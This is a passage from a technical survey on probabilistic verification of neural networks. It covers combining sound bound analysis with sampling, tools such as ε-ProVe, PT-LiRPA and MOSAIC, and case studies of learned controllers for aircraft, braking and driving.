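When refinement becomes too slow, the analysis can stop splitting and sample from what is left. The decided boxes keep their proofs, and random draws settle the undecided ones approximately. Suppose we want the probability that the margin g is positive. Let s be the total probability of the boxes on which the analysis has proved g positive, u the undecided mass, and q the unknown share of that mass on which g is positive. The answer is exactly

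s + u × q.

Sampling only needs to estimate q. Each draw selects an undecided box with probability proportional to the box's probability mass, selects a point from the input distribution restricted to that box, and runs the network on that point. An error of e in the estimate of q becomes an error of u × e in the answer.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the share observed in n independent draws lies within

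√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 draws and a confidence of 99.9% (δ = 0.001), this half-width is 0.0195. With an undecided mass of 0.05, the error in the answer is at most 0.05 × 0.0195, or about 0.001. Sampling the whole input would need 400 times as many draws, or four million, for the same guarantee.

The factor of 400 compares worst cases. If g is positive with a probability of only 0.001, and all of that probability lies in the undecided boxes, ordinary sampling is already fairly accurate and the hybrid method's advantage falls to a factor of about 20. The proofs also limit the error from an unlucky sample, because the answer must lie between s and s + u.

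If each of a program's two branches gives the event a fixed probability, the sampling error is also multiplied by the difference between those probabilities. For ten thousand draws from the undecided boxes, the error is then 0.0195 times the width of the sound interval, with 99.9% confidence. With ACAS Xu network 3-1, the example collision probability lay between 3.0% and 6.4%, so that many draws would estimate it to within 0.07 percentage points. Narrowing the interval tenfold by splitting would take about 48 million boxes.

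The table shows the results of the same calculation for undecided masses that Li and colleagues measured, and for a flat boundary of typical orientation with Gaussian inputs.

| Case | Inputs | Undecided mass | Half-width with 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu network 1-6 | 5 | 0.015 | 0.0003 |
| ACAS Xu network 3-7 | 5 | 0.076 | 0.0015 |
| Rocket lander, best case | 9 | 0.08 | 0.0016 |
| Rocket lander, worst case | 9 | 0.65 | 0.0127 |
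| Flat boundary, boxes of side 0.1 | 3,072 | 0.97 | 0.0189 |

In the last row, the proofs contribute almost nothing, and one might as well sample the whole input.

How much to split before sampling depends on the number of inputs. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many draws. Halving the undecided mass multiplies the number of boxes by 2^(d−1) for d inputs, which is also four when d is 3. With more than three inputs, halving the error eventually takes less work with extra draws than with more splitting, but doing both is more efficient than either alone. For five inputs, 10,000 times as much work divides the error by 10 with splitting alone, by 100 with sampling alone, and by 1,000 with both.

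The hybrid method helps most with conditioning. In the earlier example, an undecided mass of 0.01 meant that the posterior could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose that 30% of this mass satisfies both the event and the observation, and 20% satisfies only the observation. The posterior is then 0.013/0.020 = 0.65, and 10,000 draws would typically place it between about 0.64 and 0.66. This calculation assumes that each run either satisfies or violates the observation. With soft conditioning, Hoeffding's inequality requires an upper limit on the weights.

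### Mangal, Nori and Orso's proposal

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed an early form of this combination. They draw two inputs at random and ask how often, given that the inputs are close together, the outputs differ by more than k times the distance between them. The network passes if this happens with probability at most ε. Their algorithm works in four steps:

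1. Place two copies of the network side by side, so that one run processes a pair of inputs.
2. Work backward from the violation to a set of polyhedra that contains every violating pair. Pairs outside the polyhedra provably satisfy the property.
3. Draw pairs inside each polyhedron, discard those that are too far apart, and estimate the probability of a violation there.
4. Add up the estimates and compare the total with ε.

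The third step uses importance sampling, which draws more often from a region of interest and then weights the samples to correct for the oversampling. Suppose violations have a probability of one in a million, and the polyhedra containing them have a probability of one in 10,000. Ten thousand ordinary draws would have a 1% chance of including any violation, while the same number of draws from inside the polyhedra would include about a hundred.

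The algorithm compares its estimate directly with ε and attaches no confidence level to the verdict. If one were added, the margin of error would depend on how it was calculated. For example, 100 equally probable undecided boxes might have a total mass of 0.05 and get 100 draws each. At a joint confidence of 99.9%, computing a separate interval for each box and adding the errors gives a margin of 0.012, while applying Hoeffding's inequality once to the weighted sum gives 0.001. Mangal and colleagues reported no experiments and were still implementing the algorithm.

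### ε-ProVe: deciding boxes by sampling

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) goes further and uses samples to label the boxes themselves. Its tool, ε-ProVe, draws n points in a box and labels the whole box safe if all outputs are safe, or unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and tries again, down to a minimum size.

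If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box is unsafe, a random point is safe with probability below R, so all n sampled points are safe with probability below R^n. The experiments use n = 3,500 and R = 0.995, which makes this bound about 2.4 × 10^−8. The stated guarantee for the whole set of returned boxes is that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of each "safe" box is unsafe.

A box labeled safe may still contain unsafe inputs. In two of the tests, ε-ProVe labeled the entire domain safe. The samples alone guaranteed only that at least 99.5% of it was safe, so Marzari and colleagues used VeriNet, a sound verifier, to confirm that all of it was. At these settings, the guarantee cannot put the upper bound on a violation rate below 0.5%, even when the true rate is lower, as it was for ACAS Xu network 4-9 in PV's experiment, where the exact rate was 0.15%.

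The next table compares the share of the domain that ε-ProVe labeled safe with an exact count or a plain estimate.

| Network | Inputs | ε-ProVe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.50% in 0.4 s | 79.1%, exact, in 234 min |
| Second small test network | 2 | 43.69% in 0.3 s | 44.46%, exact, in 196 min |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.72% in 61 s | 67.59%, a million samples, in 0.6 s |
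| ACAS Xu 2-1 | 5 | 97.47% in 27 s | 99.25%, a million samples, in 0.6 s |

To get only the probability, a million ordinary samples are the better choice here. They take less than a second and, by Hoeffding's inequality, give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true value with 99.9% confidence. ε-ProVe also shows where the safe regions are, which helps if the goal is to retrain the network on the remaining regions.

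The theorem also gives a lower bound on how much of the safe region ε-ProVe finds. If boxes with sides at least k times the minimum side can make up the safe region, the tool recovers at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, this is 64% with two inputs, 33% with five, and less than 1% with 22. The bound also requires R to exceed 1 minus the volume of the smallest allowed box. The ACAS Xu run returned 2,462 safe boxes, so the smallest allowed box fills at most 0.04% of the domain and R would have to exceed 0.9996. The bound therefore doesn't cover that run, but the guarantee about unsafe volume doesn't depend on this condition.

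### PT-LiRPA: sampling the hidden neurons

Sampling can also tighten linear bound propagation, whose computed ranges for the hidden neurons tend to get looser from layer to layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which replaces these ranges with the smallest and largest values seen in a sample and then computes linear bounds as usual. In a toy network with a true output range of [−33, 18.9], CROWN alone gives [−42, 24.3] and CROWN with sampled ranges gives [−34.4, 24.2].

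The weaker of the method's two guarantees is that the linear bounds hold, with a chosen confidence, on at least a fraction R of the region. As with ε-ProVe, the rest may contain inputs with a different label. For a single neuron, the paper gives the confidence from n samples as 1 − R^n, which is correct for one end of the range. The confidence that both ends hold is lower. With 4,603 samples and R = 0.999, it is about 94.4% instead of 99%.

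The stronger guarantee covers every input in the region. To obtain it, PT-LiRPA widens each sampled range by a correction from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values. The correction depends on the gap between the two most extreme observations and on the estimated shape of the distribution's tail. If each end of each range is wrong with probability at most p, all ranges in a network with m neurons are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

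That figure assumes that the tail already has its limiting shape at the sample size used. Suppose a neuron's input dips sharply below zero on one millionth of the region. A sample of 350,000 points, the size used in the main experiments, has about a 70% chance of missing the dip, and the observed values would then not reveal it. The correction falls short even on the toy network, where the first hidden neuron has a true range of [−5, 7] and a corrected range of [−5.02, 6.99].

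The reported gains are also hard to reconcile with the confidence level. On an MNIST network, Marzari and colleagues got tighter bounds than α-CROWN at confidences up to 99.5% per neuron, but looser bounds as the confidence approached 100%. The network has at least 1,024 hidden neurons, so by their formula a total confidence of 99% requires more than 99.9995% per neuron. Yet they report a total confidence of at least 99% for their main comparisons, and they report a certified noise radius 60% larger than α-CROWN's on this network.

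In tests on VNN-COMP problems, adding PT-LiRPA to a leading sound verifier raised the number of settled problems from 70 to 72 out of 72 on one image benchmark and from 18 to 24 out of 24 on another. It also cut the total time by about 70% on both. On ACAS Xu, the verifier reported the same numbers of safe and unsafe cases with and without PT-LiRPA. The eight additional verdicts on the image benchmarks were all "safe", but they are unconfirmed because the sound verifier alone did not settle those problems.

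### Inputs close to a boundary

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) directly bounds the mass near a decision boundary, but only for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. The method samples inputs, records the network's confidence in each label, and measures how far each input can move before its label changes. With high probability over the sample, if no sampled input with confidence κ or more is within ρ of a label change, then the total mass of all inputs that meet both conditions is below ε.

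The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of inputs, because the theorem uses only two numbers per input: the network's confidence and the input's distance to a label change. One setting requires 989,534 images, whether the network has 39,000 parameters or nine million. This setting guarantees, with 99% confidence, that less than 1% of inputs above a given network confidence level lie closer to a label change than the stated distance. The guarantee holds for every level that at least 1% of inputs reach.

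The result can help predict how much probability mass would stay undecided after refinement. If the boundary cuts a box, every point in the box is within one side length of a label change. So if the sides are shorter than ρ, the total mass of the cut boxes is at most the mass of inputs with confidence below κ, plus ε. The mass of these low-confidence inputs may be large, since confidence is usually low near a boundary.

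Blohm and colleagues measure the distance to the decision boundary with either linear bounds, which never overstate it, or an attack that searches for an input with a different label and may miss the nearest one. With the attack, the theorem covers only label changes that the attack can find.

### Certain bounds against statistical ones

Boetius and colleagues argue that bounds that hold with certainty are "preferable to confidence intervals" in high-risk uses such as medicine, education, and autonomous driving and flight. Anderson and Sojoudi defend sampling in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, citing a guide by the standards body ISO which says that absolute safety never exists and the aim is tolerable risk. Their method works for any network and needs only draws from the input distribution. A plain sampling estimate is as accurate for a network with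 3,072 inputs as for one with two, while analysis with boxes is infeasible at 3,072.

The small chance that an unlucky sample gives a wrong bound is, by itself, a weak objection to sampling. Reducing that chance from one in a thousand to one in a trillion only doubles the half-width of Hoeffding's interval. A bug in a verifier is probably a greater risk, given that GuBPI and an earlier tool returned contradictory "guaranteed" bounds. Sampling can also run the deployed network with its actual rounding, whereas most proofs assume exact arithmetic.

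Very rare failures are a more serious problem because ruling them out takes many draws. If about ln(1/δ)/ε draws produce no failure, the failure probability is below ε with confidence 1 − δ. At 99.9% confidence, a limit of one in a thousand requires about 6,900 draws, and a limit of one in a billion requires about 6.9 billion. If a sound analysis has proved the program safe except on a region of probability mass u, sampling only from that region multiplies the required number of draws by u. With u at one in a million, 6,900 draws would be enough for the limit of one in a billion.

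Getting u that low is difficult because, under the growth law for smooth boundaries, reducing it from 0.05 to one in a million multiplies the number of boxes by 50,000 with two inputs and by about 6 × 10^18 with five. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead draws inputs from a probabilistic program and estimates the risk of rare failures around them by multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, three steps with a probability of 1/10 each lead to an event with a probability of 1/1,000. The paper then fits a linear model to predict the risk at other inputs, so the result is an estimate without a sound bound.

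#### A wrong input distribution

If the assumed input distribution is wrong, but no event's probability differs by more than Λ between it and the true distribution, both sound intervals and confidence intervals must be widened by Λ at each end. The error can have a larger effect on conditional probabilities. Blohm and colleagues prove that their limit changes from ε/p to (ε + Λ)/(p − Λ), where p is the minimum share of inputs that reach the confidence level. With ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%, where it no longer rules anything out.

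They ran into this problem in practice because they had to simulate new images by adding noise to existing ones. In 211 of 230 trials, the guarantees agreed with separate test images. They suggest that a mismatch between the distributions explains most of the 19 failures, which were concentrated in a few splits of the data.

A proof that a box is decided holds for every input in it, so it remains valid if the input distribution changes, and the analysis only has to recompute the box's probability. But a box that ε-ProVe labeled safe may be unsafe in up to 0.5% of its volume. If the new distribution is ten times as dense there as it is on average across the box, that part can hold 5% of the box's probability. If an adversary chooses the inputs, all of them may fall in the unsafe part. Anderson and Sojoudi warn that high-probability certificates may fail completely against adversaries.

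#### Confidence spent over many questions

A program analysis may need hundreds of confidence intervals for the same network. If 1,000 independent intervals each have a confidence of exactly 99.9%, the chance that all are correct is only 37%. The analysis can keep the total confidence at 99.9% by dividing the permitted error probability equally among the intervals, which makes each Hoeffding interval only 38% wider.

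Refinement makes the number of tests harder to count. ε-ProVe's theorem counts only the boxes it returns, but every box it tests is another chance to accept an unsafe one. This hardly matters in its experiments, because with 3,500 draws per box it can run about 40,000 tests before the total error reaches 0.1%. PT-LiRPA has less margin because it samples all neurons again after each split, while its formula counts each neuron only once.

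Stopping as soon as an estimate looks good enough, as BaB-prob does, also reduces the statistical confidence of the result. Reusing the samples that determined where to split has the same effect, because the boxes then depend on those samples. The hybrid method can avoid both problems by finishing all splits first and then drawing one new set of samples whose size was fixed in advance.

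## Case studies of controllers that decide repeatedly

A controller queries its network at every time step, and each decision changes the state that the next decision depends on. A union bound over these decisions quickly becomes too loose, so most of the studies below track sets of states from one step to the next. These studies differ in how they handle a set on which the network could make more than one decision.

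### Policies that take the highest-scoring action

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed two controllers that had learned by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each controller's network scores every action, and the controller takes the highest-scoring one. One controller balances a pendulum, which has two state variables, and the other balances a pole on a moving cart, which has four. Each network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The only randomness is a fault that, with probability 0.2, causes an action to be carried out twice.

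Their tool, MOSAIC, computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, for each box of starting states:

1. For each action, bound a function that is negative where the controller takes that action and positive where it doesn't.
2. Halve the box wherever these bounds include zero, until each piece has a single action or reaches a size limit.
3. For each piece, use interval arithmetic to find a box containing every state that can follow, once for the normal outcome and once for the fault.
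4. Continue from the new boxes until the last step.

This produces a Markov decision process, a model in which each step combines a free choice with a random outcome. The free choice is which piece of the box the state lies in, and the random outcome is whether the fault occurs. A solver then finds the choices that make failure most likely.

The free choice does not loosen the bound at the first step, because the bound has to cover the worst starting state in the box anyway, and that state lies in one of the pieces. It can loosen the bound at later steps. If the states that follow from a piece form a thin diagonal strip, the box around the strip also contains two corners that no run reaches, and the solver can still choose a dangerous action that the controller would take in one of them. The bound also loosens where pieces reach the size limit undecided, because the model has to include every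 action that is possible in them.

Bacci and Parker reached a horizon of seven steps, which is 0.14 seconds in the standard version of the cart task. The pendulum model had up to 160,000 states, and 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting the starting boxes. The cart model had up to 75,000. The analyses took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart. If the number of states in the pendulum model had grown from a single box by the same factor at every step, that factor would be about 5.5, and three more steps would bring the total to about 27 million states.

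The bound was zero for part of the pendulum's starting region, and splitting revealed more safe areas. For a randomly drawn starting state, we could average the bounds, weighted by the probability mass of each starting box. This would give only an upper bound, because the method's only lower bound is zero.

The collision avoidance method by Katz and colleagues, which stores one bound per cell, also splits cells with several possible actions until they reach a minimum size. To reduce calls to the verifier, it first runs the network at the corners of a cell. If the corners give different actions, the method splits the cell immediately, along a side chosen using the corner results. If the corners all give the same action, the verifier still has to check the interior.

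### Policies that draw their action at random

A controller can also choose randomly, with probabilities computed by the network. With two actions and a score difference of g, the usual formula (the "softmax") gives the first action a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

The probability is 0.5 at g = 0 and changes smoothly on either side. On a box where g ranges from −1 to 1, the probability ranges from 0.27 to 0.73.

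Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put such ranges into the model, making it an interval Markov decision process. The solver chooses both the piece and the worst probabilities within the intervals. The method splits a piece until no action's interval is wider than a threshold, which doesn't require narrowing the piece to a single action. Because the probabilities are continuous, sufficiently small pieces meet any positive threshold, even where g is zero. Under a highest-score policy, a piece that the boundary cuts stays undecided however small it is.

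The tests covered a bouncing ball that the controller has to keep in motion, a car following another car, and a pendulum. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Some runs used octagons, which can have diagonal sides, instead of boxes. Some also merged each new region into an earlier one that contained it, to save time. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Steps | Regions | Threshold | Merging | States | Failure bound | Minutes |
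|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small starting region | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | yes | 411 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Following a car | 7 | boxes | 0.5 | no | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 |
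| Following a car | 7 | boxes | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Following a car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The three rows for the ball's large starting region concern the same policy. The analysis with octagons proves that this policy cannot fail within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 is entirely an overestimate. Bacci and Parker found that some boxes grew large enough to contain most of the other states the controller visits, and eventually overlapped the unsafe region.

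For the car, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 cut the bound from 0.17 to 0.040 but nearly tripled the running time. Even 0.33 is a wide interval, because if one of the actions always led to failure, an extra probability of 0.33 at each of seven steps could compound to 0.94. The bound is far lower, presumably because in most boxes either action still leaves the car safe.

Most horizons in the table are the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. Building the model took most of the running time.

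### Camera images from a generator

Neither method could handle a controller that takes camera images, because an image has too many inputs to divide into boxes. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by replacing the camera with a second network. The controller steers an aircraft along a runway. The second network, a generator, produces the controller's input image from the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading error and two "latent" numbers, which stand for everything else that changes the picture. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

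The networks had to be small, and Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) list the simplifications in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The original color images of 200 by 360 pixels became gray images of 8 by 16. A plain network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to imitate the original generator, replaced it.

The analysis divides the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells and computes the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can output in each. It uses these bounds to find every cell the aircraft might enter next. It proves that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway lie near its edges, where the aircraft points away from the center and probably has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts with a heading within 10 degrees of straight,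 it reaches a small region around the centerline within 16 seconds and stays there.

These results contain no probabilities. The steering angle is also continuous, so an uncertain cell has a range of angles instead of a choice between branches.

A probabilistic version would also have to account for the latent values that the proof leaves out. During training, the latent numbers were uniform between −1 and 1, but images from the edges of that range had visible flaws, so the proof covers only values between −0.8 and 0.8, which is 64% of the latent square. If a program drew new latent numbers from the full range at every step, the other 36% would count as undecided each time. The chance that 20 draws in a row stay inside the covered part is about 0.01%.

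The guarantee also applies only to images that the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce. In the worst case, the two images differed by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This check does not cover images unlike any in the training data.

#### Resolving every cell of a braking benchmark

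Cai and colleagues also introduced an emergency-braking benchmark with the same ranges of distance and speed as the toy braking program. A verifier has to show, for each of 10,000 cells, that the car stops in time whatever images the generator produces. The controller acts 20 times per second for up to 11.9 seconds, which makes 238 decisions. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, compare the earlier results with their own:

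| Images and method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Gray, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Color, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Backward analysis contributed the most to the second row, settling 3,774 cells. It starts from the unsafe states and shows that the car cannot reach them in the remaining time from a set of states it may be in halfway through. The color row is unfinished because the analysis had not yet reached 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells.

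If the starting state is uniformly distributed, the results in the second row imply that the probability of failure is at most 34.6%, compared with 73.3% for the first row. The proved lower bound is still zero even though every cell is resolved, because a cell counts as failed after a single bad run, and other states in it may be safe. A positive lower bound would require proving that whole regions fail.

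The first two rows concern the same controller and generator, but the number of unresolved cells fell from 3,868 to none. Such counts depend heavily on the method and the computing time, so they are not typical rates for other controllers. They also don't measure how often a classifier's label is ambiguous, because the braking command here is a number between 0 and 1. A case study can still show that an analysis is feasible and where in the state space the difficult cells lie.

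Akinwande and colleagues built a different kind of generator for the color images. Its latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting, so a box of latent values corresponds to a known range of conditions. The new generator matched unseen simulator images better than the earlier one, with 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million. No one has proved that either generator's images match those from a real camera.

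### A generator and a classifier as one program

Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, write the generator and the network under analysis as a single probabilistic program:

```
z = normal(0, 1)          # 100 independent draws
image = generator(z)
scores = classifier(image)
```

The property is that, for two random images that are close together, the scores should rarely differ by more than k times the distance between the images. Mangal, Nori and Orso had proposed checking it by sampling. The new algorithm, PROLIP, instead takes a box of values for z and uses interval arithmetic to find a box containing all the resulting images. It then bounds how fast the scores can change anywhere in that second box. Each ReLU is a conditional in this language. If the intervals don't determine which branch it takes, the analysis follows both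 and encloses the two results in one box.

PROLIP also computes the probability that two independent draws of z both fall in the chosen box. It does not have to split the box further along the network's many internal branches.

The experiments ran PROLIP on single boxes for one MNIST classifier and two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The largest classifier had seven convolutional layers, one of which required a 131,072 × 131,072 matrix. Boxes extended 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 in each direction from a random center. For the MNIST classifier, the bound on the rate of change was between 11 and 18 on the smallest boxes and 115 on all the others. For those larger boxes, the computed box of images covered the classifier's entire input space, so the original box's location did not affect the bound. For the largest classifier, even the smallest boxes gave bounds above 5 × 10^14.

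Boxes of this size are also far too small to cover a useful share of the probability. With 100 Gaussian draws, a box that extends 0.1 in each direction has a mass below 10^−109, wherever its center is. The experiments show that PROLIP can process networks of this size, but they are far from bounding the whole program.

Mangal and colleagues only sketch a search that would combine many boxes, and they leave open how to choose them. Combining boxes is also difficult because a pair of draws counts only if both fall in the same box. A thousand disjoint boxes of equal mass could cover every value of z but only 0.1% of the pairs. The sketched search succeeds when the covered pairs reach a probability of 1 − ε, so with disjoint boxes it would need a single box that holds nearly all the mass. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is too strong.

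### Measured error rates in place of the network

An analysis can avoid the decision boundary by leaving out the network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The system's network has 24 layers and takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels, much larger than the 8 by 16 gray images in the runway study.

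They divide the aircraft's position into five classes, from far left to far right, and its heading into three. They then count how often the network confuses these classes on 11,108 labeled images. For headings, the counts are:

| True heading | Images | Classified as left | Classified as straight | Classified as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
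| Right | 1,972 | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

The analysis replaces the camera and the network with a random draw that has these frequencies. If the aircraft is heading straight, for example, the controller receives "straight" with probability 0.675 and "left" with probability 0.304. The rest of the system is a small program with a finite number of states, so a standard tool can compute the exact probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. For 30 steps, this takes less than 0.1 seconds regardless of the network's size. The model has no margin function, so no box is undecided.

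The frequencies are valid only if the images are independent samples from the conditions in which the system operates and those conditions do not change. Even then, they are estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate of 0.675 is within 0.023 of the true rate with 99.9% confidence. The far left of the taxiway has only 398 images, so the error there could be almost 0.10. The network classifies 38% of those images as "center", and one wrong move from that position would take the aircraft off the taxiway.

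Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to account for such uncertainties by computing confidence intervals for the failure probability, but the computation covered no more than four steps within two hours. They also left out confusions that never occurred in the data, such as classifying an aircraft heading left as "right". That error occurred in none of 2,101 images, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.33% at the same confidence level. It matters because in their model it can make the controller turn the aircraft farther left, which counts as an immediate failure.

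The model also treats each error as independent of the previous one. An aircraft that heads straight gets a wrong heading with probability 32.5%, so five wrong headings in a row would have a probability of about 0.4%. If glare or a dirty lens causes the errors, they may persist, and the probability could be close to 32.5%. The same problem affects the system's check for unreliable images, which rejects 17.9% of images, requests new ones, and stops after ten rejections in a row. The probability of ten rejections in a row is about three in 100 million if the images are independent, which they are not if all ten are taken through the same dirty lens.

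*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by measuring error rates separately for each environmental condition. The coarse classes are another weakness. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, states that it is unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model represents the environment faithfully, and that such models can also grow explosively.

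### Class probabilities instead of a branch

A program can keep the network but use its class probabilities directly, without branching on the top class. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, study systems of this kind, in which logical rules combine the outputs of one or more networks. In their driving example, one network estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and another those of braking and accelerating. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of braking and accelerating. The probability that the rules hold is

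p(brake) + p(accelerate) × (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(car in front)).

If the probabilities are 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, the rules hold with probability 0.724. A program that branched on the most likely answers would brake at a red light behind another car, so the rules would hold.

The difference is greatest near the boundary between braking and accelerating. Suppose that p(brake) ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 on some box, while the other network's outputs stay the same. The branching program obeys the rules on one side of the boundary and breaks them on the other, so the bounds on the box are [0, 1]. The formula's value varies only between 0.494 and 0.586, and this range shrinks further as the box shrinks. But the formula measures the networks' confidence that the rules hold, which may differ from how often the car obeys them. Some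 part of the system must also still choose whether the car brakes or accelerates.

#### The hardness of exact bounds

Verifying such a system means finding the smallest and largest probability that the rules can have when the input image changes slightly. Suppose a verifier has already found an interval for each of n network outputs. The formula for the rules' probability is linear in each output when the others are fixed, so its extremes occur where every output is at one end of its interval. That leaves up to 2^n combinations to check, and for general rules, computing the probability for even one combination is #P-hard.

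Manginas and colleagues conclude that the whole task is NP^#P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check given instant answers to counting problems. Their argument is informal, but a known result supports it: E-MAJSAT, which is among the hardest problems in this class, is the special case of the task in which some outputs have the interval [0, 1] and the others are fixed at 1/2. Translating the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications allows the counting to be done once at the start, but the search over combinations must still be done for every input.

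The proposed relaxation avoids that search by attaching the circuit to the networks and running interval arithmetic through both in one pass. In the example above, it would treat p(brake) and p(accelerate) as unrelated, although they always add up to 1, so it would return [0.486, 0.594] instead of [0.494, 0.586].

#### Measured scaling

In the first experiment, a network recognizes handwritten digits and the circuit computes the probability of every possible sum. Manginas and colleagues compared the relaxation with a hybrid that uses the same interval arithmetic for the network but finds the exact minimum and maximum of the circuit's output. The table shows results for pixel changes of up to 0.001.

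| Digits | Average bounds on the correct sum, relaxation | Same, hybrid | Proved robust, relaxation | Proved robust, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The relaxation loses little accuracy here and is much faster. With six digits, the hybrid finished less than 5% of the cases in 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 threads and the relaxation used one. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, the hybrid finished no cases with five or six digits. Marabou, an exact verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

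The driving experiment used 3,143 dashcam video frames, each with 230,400 input values, and two six-layer networks. Because the circuit is tiny, nearly all the looseness in the bounds comes from the networks. A frame counts as robust if the probability of obeying the rules provably stays above 0.5.

| Largest change per pixel | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
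| Frames proved robust | 96.82% | 92.68% | 82.64% | 6.21% | 0% |

Each frame took about 0.09 seconds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighboring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 0.004 apart, four times the largest change in the table. The drop to zero may occur because interval arithmetic is too loose, so it does not prove that the networks fail under such tiny changes.

The experiment also treats each frame separately. In a moving car, braking changes the next image, so the analysis would need to model that effect before it could bound the probability of a crash. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists this kind of feedback as one of the main ways in which verification methods differ, along with how they model uncertainty and dependence over time.
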